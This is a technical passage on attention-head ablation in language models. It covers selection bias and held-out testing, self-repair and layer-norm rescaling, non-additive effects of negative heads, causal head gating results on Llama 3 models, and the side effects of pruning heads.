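A researcher who tests every head and keeps the best-looking removal will nearly always find an apparent improvement. Suppose that none of a model's 144 heads has any true average effect, and that each estimated effect has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.2 points. The largest of 144 such errors averages about 2.6 standard errors, so the best removal will seem to gain about 0.5 points. The best five together will seem to gain about 2.2 points if their effects are additive. These gains disappear on new data because they come entirely from error.

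A standard error of 0.2 points is quite small for this kind of test. Suppose that removing a head changes whether the model is right on 5% of examples, with equal numbers of answers fixed and broken. Its true average effect is zero, but on N examples the measured change in accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.05 / N)

With 512 examples, the standard error is about 1 point, and removing the best of 144 such heads would seem to gain 2.6 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take 12,500 examples. Heads with mixed effects are especially likely to produce false discoveries because they change many answers without changing the average.

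Real effects shrink on new data too. If the true gains from removing single heads follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and the estimates have standard error σ, then

expected true gain = measured gain × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the fraction is one fifth, so a measured gain of 0.5 points corresponds to an expected true gain of 0.1 points.

The remedy is to choose the heads on one set of examples and measure the gain on another. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) defines its problem this way. It looks for a small set of heads whose joint removal improves a language model, using only the discovery data to guide the search, and counts a set as beneficial only if removing it raises the score on the test data. The same rule should cover every other choice, such as how many heads to remove and which kind of ablation to use. Searching over sets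 makes this separation more important, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 481 million sets of five.

Held and Yang, Halawi and colleagues, and Yeo and colleagues all measured their gains on separate test sets, so their results pass this test. The evidence is weaker for the four harmful heads in Michel et al.'s translation model, because the gains from removing them come from the same table used to identify them.

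### Does the harm belong to the head?

Even if the gain from removing a head holds up on new data, it may reflect the rest of the model as much as the head. The clearest reason is self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

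If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has made up the other 0.3 through self-repair. Self-repair has been found in many late heads across several model families on ordinary text, but it was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution. If later components add 0.7 to replace a lost 0.5, removing the head raises the logit by 0.2, so a head that supports the correct token looks harmful.

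Part of the repair needs no response from any other head or MLP. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. If r is the old divisor divided by the new one, and nothing else changes, then

change in logit = (r − 1) · original logit + r · (change in direct effect)

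Suppose the original logit is 15 and r is 1.02. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Removing one with a direct effect of 0.2 changes it by 0.30 − 0.204, or about +0.1, so this head seems to hurt although it helps. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. They advise either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream most, or holding the divisor fixed. Rescaling can't change which token ranks first, so accuracy is less vulnerable to this error than a single logit is.

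### Why single-head effects don't add up

McDougall and colleagues found that when the name movers are missing on the name task, the two negative heads supply 39% of the repair, because they have less to suppress. Backup heads supply most of the rest. They attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so without the name movers they attend to it more and raise its logit.

The negative heads also compensate for each other, since 11.10 lowers a token's score less when 10.7 has already lowered it. McDougall and colleagues found that the route through 11.10 accounts for up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss.

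In an invented example, a name mover raises the logit difference by 5. Head 10.7 then takes away 40% of that, leaving 3, and 11.10 takes away 40% of the remainder, leaving 1.8. If 10.7 is missing, 11.10 takes its 40% from the full 5, which leaves 3, so removing 10.7 raises the final logit difference by 1.2, even though 10.7 had taken away 2.

| Measure | Name mover | 10.7 | 11.10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
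| Direct effect | +5 | −2 | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| Head effect, removed alone | +1.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Shapley value | +3.27 | −0.73 | −0.73 | 1.8 |

Removing both negative heads raises the score by 3.2, more than the 2.4 predicted by adding their single-head effects. Once the name mover is removed, neither negative head has any effect, because there is nothing left for them to suppress. The name mover's effect is 1.8 with both negative heads in place and 5 without them. A head's effect therefore depends on which other heads are present, and it can change after every removal, as the image-pruning experiment suggested.

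### Learning which heads to switch off together

There are too many combinations of heads to test them all, but a researcher can use gradients to search for a good one. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts all the gates together to raise the probability that the model gives the right text.

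A gate that ends up near 1 is ambiguous. The head may be useful, or it may do nothing, in which case no pressure moves its gate at all. To separate the two cases, Nam and colleagues

1. fit the gates with no extra pressure, to get a common starting point;
2. fit them again from there with a small reward for open gates;
3. go back to the same starting point and fit them with a small reward for closed gates.

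The rewards are weak, so they should decide only the gates that matter little for the task.

| Label | Gate when pushed towards keeping | Gate when pushed towards removing |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

Each head has one gate for the whole dataset, so this method, like a signed mean, can miss large effects that cancel out. If a head helps and hurts equally, there is little overall pressure on its gate, and the method can label the head "irrelevant".

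Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on syntax, common sense and mathematics. They repeated each fit with ten random seeds. The table shows the range across the four models for heads with an interference score of at least 0.5.

| Task | Interfering in all ten runs | Interfering in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0–0.2% | 51.3–59.2% |
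| Common sense | 0–0.6% | 22.2–55.7% |
| Mathematics | 0.1–1.3% | 13.8–47.2% |

Hardly any heads interfered in all ten runs, but in some settings more than half interfered in at least one. Helpful heads were more consistent, at least in mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads were facilitating in all ten runs.

Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. The models contain several overlapping sets of heads that can do the task, and a head that supports one set may interfere with another. The toy example above makes this plausible, because a negative head's effect there ranges from 0 to −2 depending on which other heads are active.

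The other possibility is that the fitting is unstable. If each run labelled a new random 8% of heads as interfering, 57% of heads (1 − 0.92^10) would be labelled at least once in ten runs, and almost none would be labelled every time. The results for syntax are close to this. The share of runs in which each head interferes would be more informative than "all ten" and "at least one", which are the two most extreme ways to summarise ten runs.

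Nam and colleagues checked their labels by ablation. They started from the gates fitted with a reward for keeping heads, switched heads fully on or off, and compared the results. Switching off interfering heads helped and switching off facilitating heads hurt, as expected from the labels. This is limited evidence, because the fitting had already searched for gates that make the right text likely, so reopening a gate it had closed should make that text less likely in that configuration. The check confirms the labels within one run but doesn't explain why they differ between runs.

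A better test would take a head that interferes in one run and facilitates in another, and measure its effect under both sets of gates on new data. If the effect is large both times and its sign changes, the head's role depends on the other heads. If the effect is near zero both times, the labels were due to chance. Each explanation probably holds for some heads, but the published figures don't show what proportion each accounts for.

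In either case, the label "interfering" is a poor reason to delete a single head to improve a model. It is better to treat the gates from one run as giving a candidate set of heads to remove, and to test removing the whole set on new data.

### What a removal can cost

A head that lowers the score on one task may help on other text. Removing head 10.7 from GPT-2 small helps on the name task, but the model already gets nearly every prompt right, so accuracy can rise by less than one percentage point. Removing the head also increases the loss on ordinary web text, so it would make a general-purpose model worse overall.

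Side effects can be hard to predict. In another experiment, Nam and colleagues fitted gates to stop a Llama model from learning a task from examples while still letting it follow instructions. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was forming plurals, accuracy with examples fell from 98% to 0%, as intended, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. Performance with instructions held up well for three of the six tasks.

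Before removing any heads, a researcher should estimate each candidate's effect, with a standard error, separately for groups of inputs that might respond differently, such as different languages or images with unusual backgrounds. The researcher should then ablate the heads together, because their individual effects may not add up, and ideally use more than one ablation method, because some of those effects may be artifacts of zero ablation.

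Afterwards, the comparison should use new examples and include random sets of heads of the same size from the same layers. It should count both the answers that the removal fixed and those it broke. A net gain of two answers could mean two fixed and none broken, or 50 fixed and 48 broken, and in the second case the model behaves very differently from the original. Measuring loss on ordinary text, calibration, answer length and accuracy on unrelated tasks would reveal most of the harms described here. If the aim is to reduce a bias, the comparison should also measure accuracy separately for each correct answer, because retraining the heads that attend to "No" mostly replaced one bias with another.

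A head that helps elsewhere may not need to be deleted. Held and Yang point out that each of their pruned models differs from the original only in 144 on/off values, one per head. If the input language is known, a system could keep one copy of the model and switch off different heads for each language.
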